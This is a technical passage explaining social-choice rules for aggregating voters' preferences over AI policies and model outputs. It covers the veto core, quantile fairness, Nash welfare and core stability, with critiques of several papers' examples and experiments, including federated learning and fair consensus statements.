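This result depends on allowing the system to randomise. If the only options are "always a" and "always b", the majority's share of the two options is 1.2, so it can veto one, and it vetoes "always b". The minority's share is 0.8, so it cannot veto anything, and "always a" wins, as it would under majority rule. In general, a group can veto one of m options only if it makes up more than 1/m of the voters. Adding the nine mixtures from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 gives 11 options. The majority vetoes the lowest six and the minority vetoes the highest four, which leaves only p = 0.6.

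### Three voters and three actions

With more actions, the core is usually more than one policy. Suppose that three equal voters each want a different one of three actions, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the actions. As before, the policies form a triangle, and those that play action 1 more often, which voter 1 prefers, fill (1 − p₁)² of the area. A single voter needs more than two thirds of the area to block, so p₁ must be at least

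1 − √(2/3) ≈ 0.184.

Voters 1 and 2 can also act together. Both prefer the policies that play action 1 and action 2 more often, at the expense of action 3. These form a triangle with p₃² of the area. Two voters need more than a third of the area to block, so p₃ can be at most

√(1/3) ≈ 0.577.

The same limits apply to the other actions, and all three voters together never agree on an improvement. The core therefore contains every policy that gives each action a probability between about 0.184 and 0.577, and these policies make up 19% of the triangle. They include the equal split and a policy with probabilities of 0.184, 0.239 and 0.577, which gives one voter about three times as much as another with the same claim.

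The cutting algorithm ends up close to this lopsided policy when the slack is small. Voter 1 first removes the policies that play action 1 less than 18.4% of the time. Those policies form a long strip along one edge of the triangle, so even a narrow cut uses up a third of the area. Voter 2 has to remove the same area from the smaller triangle that remains, and this cut reaches 23.9% for action 2. Voter 3's cut reaches 57.7% for action 3. The last voter does best purely because of the order. Choosing the order at random would give everyone the same chance beforehand but would still produce an unequal policy. If the voters cut simultaneously and at equal speed, as in veto by consumption, symmetry would give each action a third.

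The minimum that the core guarantees also shrinks quickly as the number of actions grows. If ten voters each want a different one of ten actions, a single voter is guaranteed their preferred action only 1.2% of the time.

### Whether the core rules out waste

A sensible rule should not choose a policy if every voter would prefer the same alternative. Alamdari and colleagues state that every policy in the core with slack ε is ε-Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy gives every voter a return at least ε higher and at least one voter a return more than ε higher. They reason that all the voters together could veto any policy that failed this condition.

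This does not follow, because whether a coalition can block a policy depends on the volume of policies it prefers. For the coalition of all voters, the blocking threshold is 1 − 1 + ε = ε, so they can block a policy only if the policies they all prefer to it fill at least a fraction ε of the polytope. Those policies may fill less than that, even if some of them are much better for everyone.

A policy can be in the core without being ε-Pareto optimal. Suppose three voters want action a, two want b, and nobody wants c. Let ε be 0.01, and let the policy play a 51% of the time, b 40% and c 9%. The policies that everyone prefers to this one form a triangle with 0.09² = 0.0081 of the area of the policy space. That is less than ε, so the voters together cannot block the policy, and no smaller coalition can either. Yet dividing c's 9% equally between a and b would raise every voter's return by 0.045,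 which is 4.5 times ε.

The gap widens with the number of actions. Suppose there are ten actions and nobody wants eight of them. If a policy spends a fraction w of its time on the unwanted actions, then w⁹ of the polytope is better for everyone. At ε = 0.01, a policy can therefore spend 59% of its time on unwanted actions and still be in the core. Keeping that share below 1% would require a slack of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too fine for sampling-based volume estimates.

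Chaudhury and colleagues use a definition of ε-Pareto optimality that does follow from the core. A model meets it if at most a fraction ε of all models are better for some participants and worse for none. This guarantee is weak, since even a tiny fraction of the models could include some that are far better for everyone. With zero slack, the problem largely disappears for policies, because if one policy is strictly better for every voter, so are all the policies close enough to it, and together they fill a positive volume.

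The cutting algorithm avoids the problem even with positive slack, because its last step picks the policy with the highest sum of returns among those that survive the cuts. If another policy were at least as good for every voter and better for at least one, it would also have survived the cuts and had a higher sum, so the algorithm would have picked it instead. The returned policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the full sense. A developer who takes any other policy from the core has to check separately that it does not waste time on actions nobody wants.

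## Quantile fairness

With n voters, the veto core guarantees a single voter a rank of only about 1/n. Quantile fairness sets the same minimum rank for every voter, one that doesn't have to shrink as more voters join. The idea comes from fair division, the study of how to divide goods among people who value them differently.

### Sharing goods that cannot be split

Suppose n people must divide m indivisible goods, such as the contents of a house. They may value combinations of goods in any way, as long as an extra item never makes a bundle worse. One approach to fairness sets a benchmark for each person, called their share, which depends only on their own valuation and the number of people. A division is fair if each person receives a bundle they value at least as much as their share.

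The best-known shares are too demanding to guarantee in every case. The proportional share is 1/n of the value a person places on all the goods together, where n is the number of people. If two people want a single item, they can't both receive this share. The maximin share is the most value a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* that for unrestricted valuations, no fixed fraction of either share is always achievable.

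Quantile fairness compares each person's bundle with a random one. If each good goes to one of n people drawn at random, a person's random bundle contains each good with probability 1/n. A bundle is q-quantile fair to a person if, with probability at least q, it is at least as good to them as the random bundle. This depends only on how the person ranks bundles, so multiplying their valuation by a positive number doesn't affect whether a bundle is q-quantile fair.

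There is a limit to how high q can be. Suppose there are n − 1 goods and each of the n people wants at least one of them. Someone must get nothing, and the random bundle is empty with probability

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

An empty bundle is therefore q-quantile fair only if q is at most this value. The value is 1/2 for two people and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, as the number of people grows.

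In the other direction, q = 1/n always works. If each person vetoes the divisions they find unacceptable, and these make up less than 1/n of all possible divisions, at least one division survives. But people who care only about their own bundles can't veto arbitrary divisions, because anyone who rejects a bundle must also reject every smaller bundle inside it, whatever the others receive. This forces different people's vetoes to overlap, so each person may be able to veto a fixed fraction of all divisions, however many people there are. Whether this is possible depends on an old problem in combinatorics.

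### The Erdős matching conjecture

In 1965 Paul Erdős asked how many sets of k elements one can pick from a larger collection without picking n sets that are all disjoint. One obvious way to pick many is to take every set within a fixed group of kn − 1 elements, which is one too few for n disjoint sets. Another is to take every set that contains at least one of n − 1 fixed elements. Erdős conjectured that the larger of these two families is always the largest possible.

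In fair division, the elements are goods and the sets are bundles that a person would accept. Each person must get an acceptable bundle, and the bundles must be disjoint. Since people accept different bundles, the argument needs a "rainbow" version of the conjecture, with n families of sets and one set taken from each. Babichenko and colleagues proved that if the rainbow version is true, q = 1/(2e), or about 0.18, always works. Without assuming the conjecture, they proved that any q below 1/e works if each person values a bundle only for its best item. If a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, they proved that any q below 0.14/e, or about 0.05, works for large numbers of people.

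*Thinned Quantile Shares Are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, May 2026) removed the factor of two. The earlier proof incurred this factor because it uses bundles of a single size, and a random bundle exceeds its average size about half the time. The new proof adds many worthless dummy goods and makes each good slightly less likely to enter the random bundle. The bundle then almost never exceeds the chosen size, so the factor disappears. If the rainbow conjecture holds, q = 1/e always works, which matches the upper limit.

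Jain and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on the conjecture. They "thin" the random bundle, so that it contains each good with probability c/n instead of 1/n, and require q = e^(−c). This is always achievable with c = 1/250, and with c = 1/10 when there are very many people. The guarantee is much weaker than the original. For someone who cares only about how many items they get, when there are many items to divide, it amounts to a fraction c of an equal split, which is 0.4% for c = 1/250.

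The rainbow conjecture was still open in November 2026. *Rainbow Matchings in $K_{r+1}$-free Graphs* (Lu, Ma and Peng, 2026) lists the proved cases, including sets of two elements, and sets of three when there are enough elements. For larger sets, the best general result it lists requires a large n and more than twice as many elements as n disjoint sets would fill. *Rainbow matchings in non-uniform hypergraph systems* (Raeisi, 2026) gives the same factor of two. But the proof of q = 1/e needs the conjecture to hold when there are only slightly more elements than the disjoint sets would fill.

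More has been proved about the ordinary conjecture, which concerns a single family of sets. In *A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings*, Chi, Sun and Wang (2026) proved it in October 2026 for any fixed set size, once the number of disjoint sets is large enough. Fair division needs a result for a fixed number of disjoint sets whose size can grow, because the number of people is fixed while the bundles grow with the dummy goods. Mishra (2026) had presented a proof of the full conjecture in March, in *Erdős Matching (Conjecture) Theorem*, but Chi and colleagues still describe it as open in general for sets of five or more elements. Even a complete proof would cover only people with identical valuations.

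### A guarantee for policies

Policies avoid the whole difficulty, because they can be averaged and indivisible goods cannot. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy π q-quantile fair if, for every voter i,

vol{x in O : x · R_i ≤ J_i(π)} ≥ q · vol(O).

In terms of ranks, this means F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ q, so every voter likes π at least as much as a fraction q of all policies. The paper also describes such a policy as being in each voter's "top q-fraction", but the formula puts it in the top 1 − q fraction. For example, a policy with rank 0.9 is in the top 10%. The theorems use the formula.

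Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every voter a rank of at least 1/e. The policy is the centroid of the occupancy polytope, which is the average of all its points. Their proof uses an inequality that Branko Grünbaum published in 1960. If a flat cut passes through the centroid of a convex shape in d dimensions, each of the two pieces has at least a fraction

(d/(d + 1))^d

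of the volume. This fraction is 1/2 in one dimension and 4/9 in two, and it falls towards 1/e without ever reaching it.

A triangle shows where the numbers come from. Its centroid lies a third of the way from the base to the opposite corner, so a cut through the centroid parallel to the base leaves a smaller triangle at that corner with sides two thirds as long and 4/9 of the area. In d dimensions, the centroid of a cone lies 1/(d + 1) of the way from the base to the tip, so the same cut leaves a smaller cone scaled by d/(d + 1), with (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least this fraction of the volume on each side.

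To apply it to voter i, we cut the polytope along the policies that give this voter the same return as the centroid. Returns are linear, so the cut is flat and passes through the centroid. The policies that are no better than the centroid for this voter form one of the two pieces. Their share of the volume is the centroid's rank for this voter, so the rank is at least (d/(d + 1))^d. The same argument applies to every voter, and the centroid does not depend on the voter, so this one policy gives all of them the guarantee at once.

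The dimension d is at most one less than the number of state-action pairs, because the shares of time add up to one. If there are ℓ pairs, the guarantee is therefore at least

((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1).

The centroid's guarantee does not depend on the number of voters, even if each has a different reward function.

The centroid can be a poor choice because it does not depend on the voters' preferences. If all 100 voters in the two-action example wanted a, the centroid would still play b half the time. Alamdari and colleagues note that it may have a rank of little more than 1/e even when another policy has a rank of 0.99 for every voter.

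### Why no higher guarantee is possible

No better bound holds for every problem with ℓ state-action pairs. Suppose there is one state, with three actions and three voters, and each voter dislikes a different action. Voter 1 gets a reward of 0 when the system plays action 1 and 1 otherwise, and likewise for the others. Every policy plays some action at least a third of the time. Let this be action 1, with probability p₁. The policies that are no better for voter 1 are those that play action 1 at least as often. They form a smaller triangle within the triangle of all policies, with (1 − p₁)² of its area, so voter 1's rank is at most (2/3)² = 4/9. Every policy therefore leaves some voter with a rank of 4/9 or less, and only the equal split gives all three voters exactly 4/9.

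With ℓ actions and ℓ voters, the same reasoning gives ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which equals the guarantee. In the paper's printed example, each voter likes one action instead of disliking one. With three actions, the equal split then has a rank of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 for everyone, which is above the limit of 4/9 the example is meant to establish. Reversing the sign of the rewards corrects the example, and the theorem still holds.

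The two versions also show that a policy can rank higher for a voter who gets a low return from it than for one who gets close to their best possible return. With ten actions, a voter who likes only one of them gives the equal split a rank of 0.61, although the system plays that action only 10% of the time. A voter who dislikes only one action gives the same policy a rank of 0.39. The system avoids that action 90% of the time, but most policies avoid it even more often.

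### Finding the fairest policy

The max-quantile rule picks a policy with the highest q that every voter can have. Alamdari and colleagues find it with a binary search:

1. Guess a value of q.
2. For each voter, find the return that corresponds to rank q.
3. Use a linear program to check whether some policy gives every voter at least the return found for them.
4. If it does, try a higher q. If not, try a lower one.
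5. Once the range is narrow enough, pick the policy with the highest sum of returns among those that meet the final q.

The last step makes the result Pareto optimal, for the same reason as in the cutting algorithm for the veto core.

Suppose there are three actions and two voters, one of whom wants only a and the other only b. To give a voter a rank of q, the system must play that voter's action with probability at least 1 − √(1 − q). Each voter needs 29.3% at q = 0.5, which is feasible, and 50% at q = 0.75, which is just feasible, but the 64.6% needed at q = 0.875 is impossible for both. The rule therefore plays a and b with probability 1/2 each, giving both voters a rank of 0.75. The centroid would play c, which neither voter wants, a third of the time and give each voter a rank of only 5/9.

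### Group sizes make no difference

In the running example, the two groups' ranks are p and 1 − p, and the lower of these is highest at p = 0.5. The result would be the same with 99 voters against one, because max-quantile maximizes the lowest rank among all voters, and adding a voter with the same preferences as an existing one does not change the lowest rank.

The veto core, by contrast, selects p = 0.6. If a fraction s of the voters have identical preferences, the veto core with negligible slack guarantees them a rank of at least s, while max-quantile guarantees them at least 1/e, or about 37%, whatever their size. The core's guarantee is therefore stronger for a group with more than about 37% of the voters, unless the polytope has very few dimensions, and max-quantile's is stronger for a smaller group. Giving every group the same guarantee regardless of size makes sense if each voter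 represents a party with equal standing, such as a department or a member state. It's much harder to defend for a population of individuals, because one person with unusual preferences could claim as much of the outcome as everyone else combined.

Group sizes can still matter in the last step of the algorithm, which maximises the sum of returns. Suppose there are three actions. One voter wants only a, another dislikes only a, 60 want only b and 40 want only c. The first two voters are directly opposed, so the highest possible q is 0.5, and the system must play a exactly 29.3% of the time. It must also play b and c at least 29.3% of the time each, regardless of how many voters want them. The last step gives the remaining 12.1% to b, because more voters want b than c.

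### Rules that count approvals or add up ranks

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt two voting rules that take account of how many voters favor a policy. Under approval with threshold α, a voter approves every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Plurality is the case α = 1, in which voters approve only their best policies. Borda adds up the ranks voters give each policy and chooses the one with the highest total.

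If α is at most 1/e, some policy has everyone's approval, and the max-quantile algorithm finds one. Higher thresholds may require leaving some voters out, and deciding which ones is hard.

The proof for plurality starts from a network of points joined by lines. Each point is a voter, and each line is a state where the system must choose between two actions, one favored by the voter at each end. A voter's best policy chooses their action on every line they touch, so two voters who share a line can't both have their best policy. The largest number of voters that one policy can fully satisfy is therefore the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than a fraction 1/√n of that number.

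Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the approval winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each state represents a statement that can be made true or false. Each voter wants a particular action in each of two states, and the voter's return is the sum of the probabilities of those actions. This return exceeds 1.5 for only one policy in eight. A voter with such a return must get the preferred action more than half the time in both states, so rounding the probabilities gives an answer to the puzzle. A fast way to find the approval winner would therefore solve the puzzle too. Neither this result nor the guarantee of 1/e covers thresholds between 1/e and 7/8.

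Approval needs only one yes-or-no variable per voter, and standard mixed-integer programming software solved it for ten voters. But in the running example, approval does not help the minority once α is above 0.5. The two groups then approve no policy in common, so the 60 voters who want a decide the outcome, and choosing the approved policy with the highest sum of returns gives p = 1.

Quantile fairness also guarantees a policy a minimum Borda score. If a policy is q-quantile fair, each of the n voters gives it a rank of at least q, so its Borda score is at least qn. No policy can score more than n, because no rank exceeds 1. A q-quantile fair policy therefore gets at least a fraction q of the best Borda score. In the running example, the max-quantile policy p = 0.5 scores 50, and the best score is 60, at p = 1. The max-quantile policy gets 83% of the best score, well above the guaranteed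 50%.

The Borda winner itself is easier to find if it puts every voter on the upper part of their S-shaped curve F_i, above the steepest point. The sum of ranks then has no misleading local peaks in the region to be searched, and convex optimisation finds the winner quickly. Alamdari and colleagues used this method in their experiment after checking that some policy put every voter above the steepest point. They approximated the flattening part of each curve with straight lines.

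### The warehouse experiment

The experiment compared six rules on the problem with five warehouses and 243 states. A warehouse that the system does not inspect can slip from normal to risky and from risky to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 at each step. An inspection returns it to normal. Each voter cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points for every step in which one of them has an incident and is not inspected. Each voter also loses one point for every inspection.

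The first scenario had five voters, who each cared about a different warehouse. In the second, ten voters each cared about a random subset of the warehouses. Alamdari and colleagues generated ten versions of the problem and averaged the results. They rescaled each voter's return to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, then computed the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is 0 when all returns are equal and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, which is high only if no voter's return is very low.

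| Rule | Gini, 5 voters | Nash, 5 voters | Gini, 10 voters | Nash, 10 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile had the most equal returns in both scenarios. With five voters, its Gini index was only about 0.004 lower than Borda's, with a standard error of about 0.002 on each figure. The two rules had almost the same Nash welfare. With ten voters, max-quantile's Gini index was clearly lower than Borda's, but its Nash welfare was also lower, by 0.033. That gap is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.023 and 0.026, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the extra equality left the typical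 voter somewhat worse off. Plurality, which the paper mentions but does not include in the table, was optimal for one voter and ignored almost all the others.

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules did badly largely because of the experiment's design. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each voter's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of voters. With ten voters, one person's losses could count 40 times as much as another's. The utilitarian rule added up these scaled returns and almost ignored one voter. The egalitarian rule maximised the lowest return, which tended to belong to the voter with the largest factor because the returns were mostly penalties. Both rules were then judged on how equal the returns were on a rescaled measure that neither had used.

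This confirms that the utilitarian and egalitarian rules are sensitive to scale, but it doesn't show that ranks are fairer than returns. A fairer test would have rescaled the rewards before applying those rules. In the running example, the egalitarian rule with rescaled rewards picks p = 0.5, as max-quantile does. The rules can differ when there are more actions. If one voter wants only a and another dislikes only a, the rescaled egalitarian rule plays a with probability 0.5, while max-quantile with three actions plays it with probability 0.293. The experiment also left out the veto core and the rule that maximises Nash welfare directly, so max-quantile has not yet been compared with its closest alternatives.

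Borda's good results are surprising, since in the running example it gives the majority everything. They may be partly due to how the Borda policy was computed, because the search appears to have covered only policies that put every voter above the steepest point of their curve. That would have ruled out policies that ignore some voters.

The number of dimensions probably matters as well. Add a third action to the running example that nobody wants. Borda now maximises

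60(1 − (1 − p)²) + 40(1 − p²),

which is highest at p = 0.6 instead of p = 1. Each extra bit of probability raises a voter's rank by less than the one before, so the rule gains more by giving some time to the minority. With ten actions, eight of them unwanted, Borda plays a 51% of the time, which is almost the same as max-quantile. The warehouse problem has over a thousand dimensions, so a similar effect could explain why the two rules gave such similar results there. The five-voter scenario also had no majority to protect anyone from, because each voter cared about a different warehouse.

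## Core stability and Nash welfare

The veto core and quantile fairness compare policies by rank, so they don't account for how much a voter gains in moving from one rank to the next. Core stability uses the returns themselves. A policy is core stable if no coalition could do better for its members with only its proportional share of the outcome. Whether a policy meets this condition depends on the zero point chosen for each voter's returns.

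### Objecting with a proportional share

Let u_i(π) be voter i's return from policy π, measured so that it is never negative. A coalition with a share s of the voters objects to π if some other policy π′ satisfies

s · u_i(π′) ≥ u_i(π) for every member i,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. A policy is core stable if no coalition objects to it. The factor s stands for limited control: 40% of the voters could run their own policy 40% of the time, and the definition assumes that they get nothing in the remaining time.

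In the running example, the 60 voters who want a can secure a return of 0.6 with their share, so they object whenever p is below 0.6. The other 40 can secure 0.4, so they object whenever p is above 0.6. A coalition that mixes the groups can't object to p = 0.6. The returns of one voter from each group add up to 1 under any policy, and to only s after scaling by the coalition's share s, so the two voters can't both gain. The only core-stable policy is therefore p = 0.6, which is also the only policy in the veto core.

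Core stability and the veto core differ when there are more actions. If three equal voters each want a different action, each objects unless the system plays their action at least a third of the time, so only the equal split is core stable. The veto core allows one voter's action to fall to 18.4%. With ten voters and ten actions, core stability guarantees each voter 10%, compared with 1.2% under the veto core. Core stability also implies Pareto optimality without any slack, because the coalition of all voters has s = 1 and objects to any policy that spends time on actions nobody wants.

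### Maximising the product of returns

Nash welfare, which the warehouse experiment used as a measure, can also serve as a rule. Maximising it means maximising the product of the voters' returns, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. In the running example that sum is, per head,

0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The slope of 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p) is 0.6/p − 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. Halving a voter's return lowers its logarithm by the same amount whether the return starts at 1 or at 0.1, and the logarithm falls without limit as the return approaches zero. The rule therefore never leaves a voter with nothing if some policy gives everyone something.

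Maximising Nash welfare always produces a core-stable policy when the system can mix its options. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues give the key steps in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Let π be the policy with the highest Nash welfare, and let π′ be any other. Suppose the system shifts a small fraction t of its time from π to π′. Voter i's return changes by t(u_i(π′) − u_i(π)), so its logarithm changes by about t(u_i(π′)/u_i(π) − 1). The sum of logarithms was already at its maximum, so these changes can't add up to a gain. With n voters, this means

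Σ u_i(π′)/u_i(π) ≤ n.

Now suppose a coalition with share s objected to π and proposed π′. Each member's ratio would be at least 1/s, and at least one would be higher. The coalition has sn members, so their ratios alone would add up to more than n. The other voters' ratios can't be negative, so the total would break the inequality.

The argument needs returns that change in a straight line as the system mixes two policies, which they do in the occupancy polytope.

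### A compromise action

Suppose the system in the running example can also take an action c, which is worth 0.9 to both groups. Playing a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time still gives the groups 0.6 and 0.4, while always playing c gives both 0.9. Always playing c now maximizes Nash welfare, which can be checked by applying the inequality per head. Switching from c to a would give an average ratio of 0.6 × 1/0.9, or about 0.67, and switching to b would give about 0.44. Neither exceeds 1, so no shift away from c raises Nash welfare.

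Core stability alone doesn't require this. The system could split its time equally between a and c, giving the majority 0.95 and the minority 0.45. The minority could secure only 0.4 by itself, so it has no objection. The range of core-stable policies can be wide, and maximizing Nash welfare selects one of them.

Maximizing the sum of rewards also selects c here, but it gives a different result from maximizing Nash welfare when the compromise is worse. If c is worth only 0.55 to each group, the sum is highest when the system always plays a, which leaves the minority with nothing. Nash welfare is highest when the system plays c 89% of the time and a the other 11%, which gives the majority 0.60 and the minority 0.49. Maximizing Nash welfare excludes c only when c is worth less than 0.5, because an even mix of a and b would then give both groups more.

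### Scale and the zero point

Alamdari and colleagues object that rules which maximise a welfare function, including Nash welfare, are not affine invariant. This is correct for unprocessed returns, but for Nash welfare the problem arises only from adding a constant to a voter's rewards, which can change the best policy. Doubling the rewards doubles the product of voters' returns for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

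If each minority voter gets an extra 0.5 whatever the system does, a is worth 0.5 to them and b is worth 1.5. Their preferences are the same as before, but Nash welfare now picks p = 0.9 instead of 0.6. Raising the constant to 0.67 pushes p to 1. The constant makes the minority look well off already, so the rule does less for them. Maximizing the sum of rewards has the opposite weakness, because adding constants doesn't change the choice but rescaling a voter's rewards can.

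Rescaling removes the dependence on both. Alamdari and colleagues give the formula themselves, with the minimum and maximum taken over all policies:

(J_i(π) − min J_i) / (max J_i − min J_i).

Subtracting each voter's minimum return cancels any added constant, and dividing by the range cancels any multiplier. Maximising the product of these rescaled returns is therefore affine invariant. It also requires no volume estimates, since two linear programs per voter find the minimum and maximum, and one convex program finds the policy. Affine invariance is a good reason to reject welfare functions of raw rewards, but not a reason to prefer ranks to rescaled Nash welfare.

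The drawback of this formula is that it requires a normative choice about what counts as zero. It sets zero at each voter's worst possible policy, so the result can depend on actions that the system never takes. Suppose a new action d is worth −1 to each majority voter and 0 to each minority voter. Nobody wants d, and the system won't play it. But adding d lowers the majority's zero to −1, so a return of 0 now counts as a moderate success for them, and p falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

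A developer could instead set each group's zero point at an existing policy and count only improvements on it. If that policy is the even split in the two-action example, no other policy is better for both groups, so the split would stay in place. Nash welfare also doesn't resolve the objection about cheap food and caviar. It doesn't depend on the scale of each group's utilities, so a group with twice as much at stake gets no more influence, even if the developer could measure the stakes accurately.

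### Core-stable federated learning

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the core to federated learning. It defines a participant's utility as a constant M minus the model's average loss (prediction error) on that participant's data. M must exceed the worst possible loss so that utility stays positive, and it also sets the loss at which utility would be zero.

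Their method, CoreFed, trains a model to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the participants' utilities. In each round, it divides each participant's proposed update by that participant's current utility before adding the updates, so participants with the lowest utility have the most influence. The researchers proved that the result is core stable if every utility function is concave, meaning that a participant's utility from the average of two models is at least the average of its utilities from each. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. For neural networks, they proved only that no coalition can gain much by switching to a model with similar parameters.

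They compared CoreFed with FedAvg. The first five tests had three participants each, and the last had ten.

| Test | Lowest utility, FedAvg | Lowest utility, CoreFed | Average, FedAvg | Average, CoreFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 1.68 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Photographs, small network | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
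| Photographs, larger network | 0.25 | 1.63 | 2.35 | 2.71 |
| Photographs, noise added for two participants | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| Photographs, ten participants | 1.15 | 1.42 | 2.52 | 2.55 |

CoreFed raised both the lowest utility and the average in every test. As evidence of core stability, the researchers checked that the ratios of FedAvg's utilities to CoreFed's added up to less than the number of participants. This check compares CoreFed only with FedAvg's model, whereas core stability rules out objections based on any model.

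The noise test doesn't quite fit the researchers' motivation for CoreFed, which is that core stability stops a participant with poor data from harming the others. CoreFed helped the participant with the noisiest data most, raising its utility from 1.42 to 1.95, while the other two lost 0.02 and 0.03. This is expected, because dividing by utility gives more weight to participants whose utility is low.

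The paper's worked example also depends on the zero point. Under the first model, two participants have a loss of 1 and a third has a loss of 1,000. Under the second, the losses are 10, 10 and 900. FedAvg prefers the second model because its total loss is lower. The paper argues that the first two participants could object, since the first model would cut their losses tenfold. This holds if each participant's constant is just above their own worst loss, which is 10 for these two, because their utility from the second model is then almost zero. But if all three share a constant of 1,001, the first two already have utilities of 991 from the second model. That is far more than two thirds of the 1,000 they would get from the first, so their objection fails. The experiments used one shared constant for each dataset. The paper gives a constant of 3 for the photographs but reports utilities as high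 as 3.46 for the larger network, so that test must have used another value.

Two years later, Chaudhury and colleagues called the assumptions behind these guarantees "impractical", because neural networks don't have concave utilities, and used ranks instead. Even where core stability is possible, it can leave everyone with low utility. In their example of nine participants against one outlier, everyone gets about 0.1, the same as under maximising the lowest utility.

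Both problems arise because the participants must settle on one fixed model. If the server could draw a model at random for each use, it could use the nine participants' favourite 90% of the time and the outlier's 10%. Maximising Nash welfare gives this mixture, in which the nine get about 0.9 each and the outlier gets 0.1. Policies in a Markov decision process can always be mixed in this way, so the successor's criticism doesn't apply to them.

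### A lottery over texts

Language models can mix too, because they can produce different texts on different occasions. Blair and Larson (2026) use this in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, which treats writing a group statement as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model prompted with a participant's opinion stands in for that participant. The participant's utility from a finished statement is the probability that this model would write it.

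The method has three steps:

1. List the possible statements as a tree that branches at each token, and compute every participant's utility from each one.
2. Find the lottery over complete statements with the highest Nash welfare.
3. Turn the lottery into a writing policy. At each point in the text, the probability of a token is the share of the lottery's remaining probability that lies on statements continuing with that token.

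Blair and Larson prove that the policy reproduces the lottery exactly, so the policy is in the *ex-ante core*, which means that no coalition would object to the lottery before anyone draws a statement from it.

In their example, one participant favours solar power and the other favours nuclear. A statement calling for a diverse clean-energy portfolio has a utility of 0.56 for the solar supporter and 0.63 for the nuclear supporter. In the same order, the utilities are 0.49 and 0.14 for a statement that prioritises solar, 0.20 and 0.60 for "go nuclear", and 0.10 and 0.10 for "wait and see". Nash welfare puts all the probability on the portfolio statement, as it did with the compromise action.

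The method works only if good statements are on the list. Three candidate tokens at each of 50 positions would give about 7 × 10²³ statements, so Blair and Larson shorten the tree by choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time. The core guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. Blair and Larson prove that the loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the shortened tree may omit the statements that everyone likes. Without the portfolio statement, the best lottery in the illustration picks the solar statement 31% of the time and the nuclear one 69% of the time, and the expected utilities fall to 0.29 and 0.46.

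Blair and Larson also tested the guarantee on a small artificial tree with four choices of three tokens each, and searched for the coalition with the most to gain by leaving. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery at any level of disagreement. Coalitions could improve on the statement with the highest total utility, and their gains grew sharply as opinions polarised. The test confirms the theorem on simulated participants, but it doesn't show that the utilities match what people want. Multiplying token probabilities also favours short texts. Adding twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, would cut a statement's utility to about 1% of its former value, even if its meaning stayed the same.

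### After the draw

An ex-ante guarantee protects a group's chances but doesn't ensure that any particular output gives the group what it wants. In the running example, the policy p = 0.6 gives the minority a 40% chance of getting everything it wants and a 60% chance of getting nothing. If a chatbot answers the same question thousands of times, each side's share of the answers will be close to its probability. Over 100 independent answers, b would usually appear between 30 and 50 times. If a group publishes only one statement, there is only one draw, and the losing side gets nothing even though it had a chance of winning.

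If a and b are the only possible texts, neither is core stable by itself, because the minority gets nothing from a and the majority gets nothing from b, so each group objects to the other's text. A compromise text worth 0.9 to both would be core stable by itself, and Nash welfare would choose it with certainty. The gap between fair chances and a fair result is therefore widest when no good compromise exists.

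For a single statement, Blair and Larson drop the core requirement and look for the text that is best for the worst-off participant. Their search is not guaranteed to find this text. Beam search keeps the four most promising partial texts at each step, and finite lookahead explores four tokens ahead before choosing one. The objective ignores group size, so one dissenter among 100 has as much influence on the text as a group of 40.

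They tested both searches on three issues from the Habermas Machine data. The Habermas Machine is a system that drafts group statements and has participants critique and rank them. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a participant's model assigns the text a higher probability. For each statement they took the highest perplexity among the participants, then averaged across issues and three runs.

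| Method | Worst participant's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with the same small model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

A perplexity of 2.87 means that the least satisfied participant's model gave each token a typical probability of about 35%, compared with 6% for the original Habermas Machine statements. But beam search selected texts by the same perplexity that the test measured, so its lower perplexity mainly shows that the search works. A different model wrote the original statements, which may account for part of their higher perplexity.

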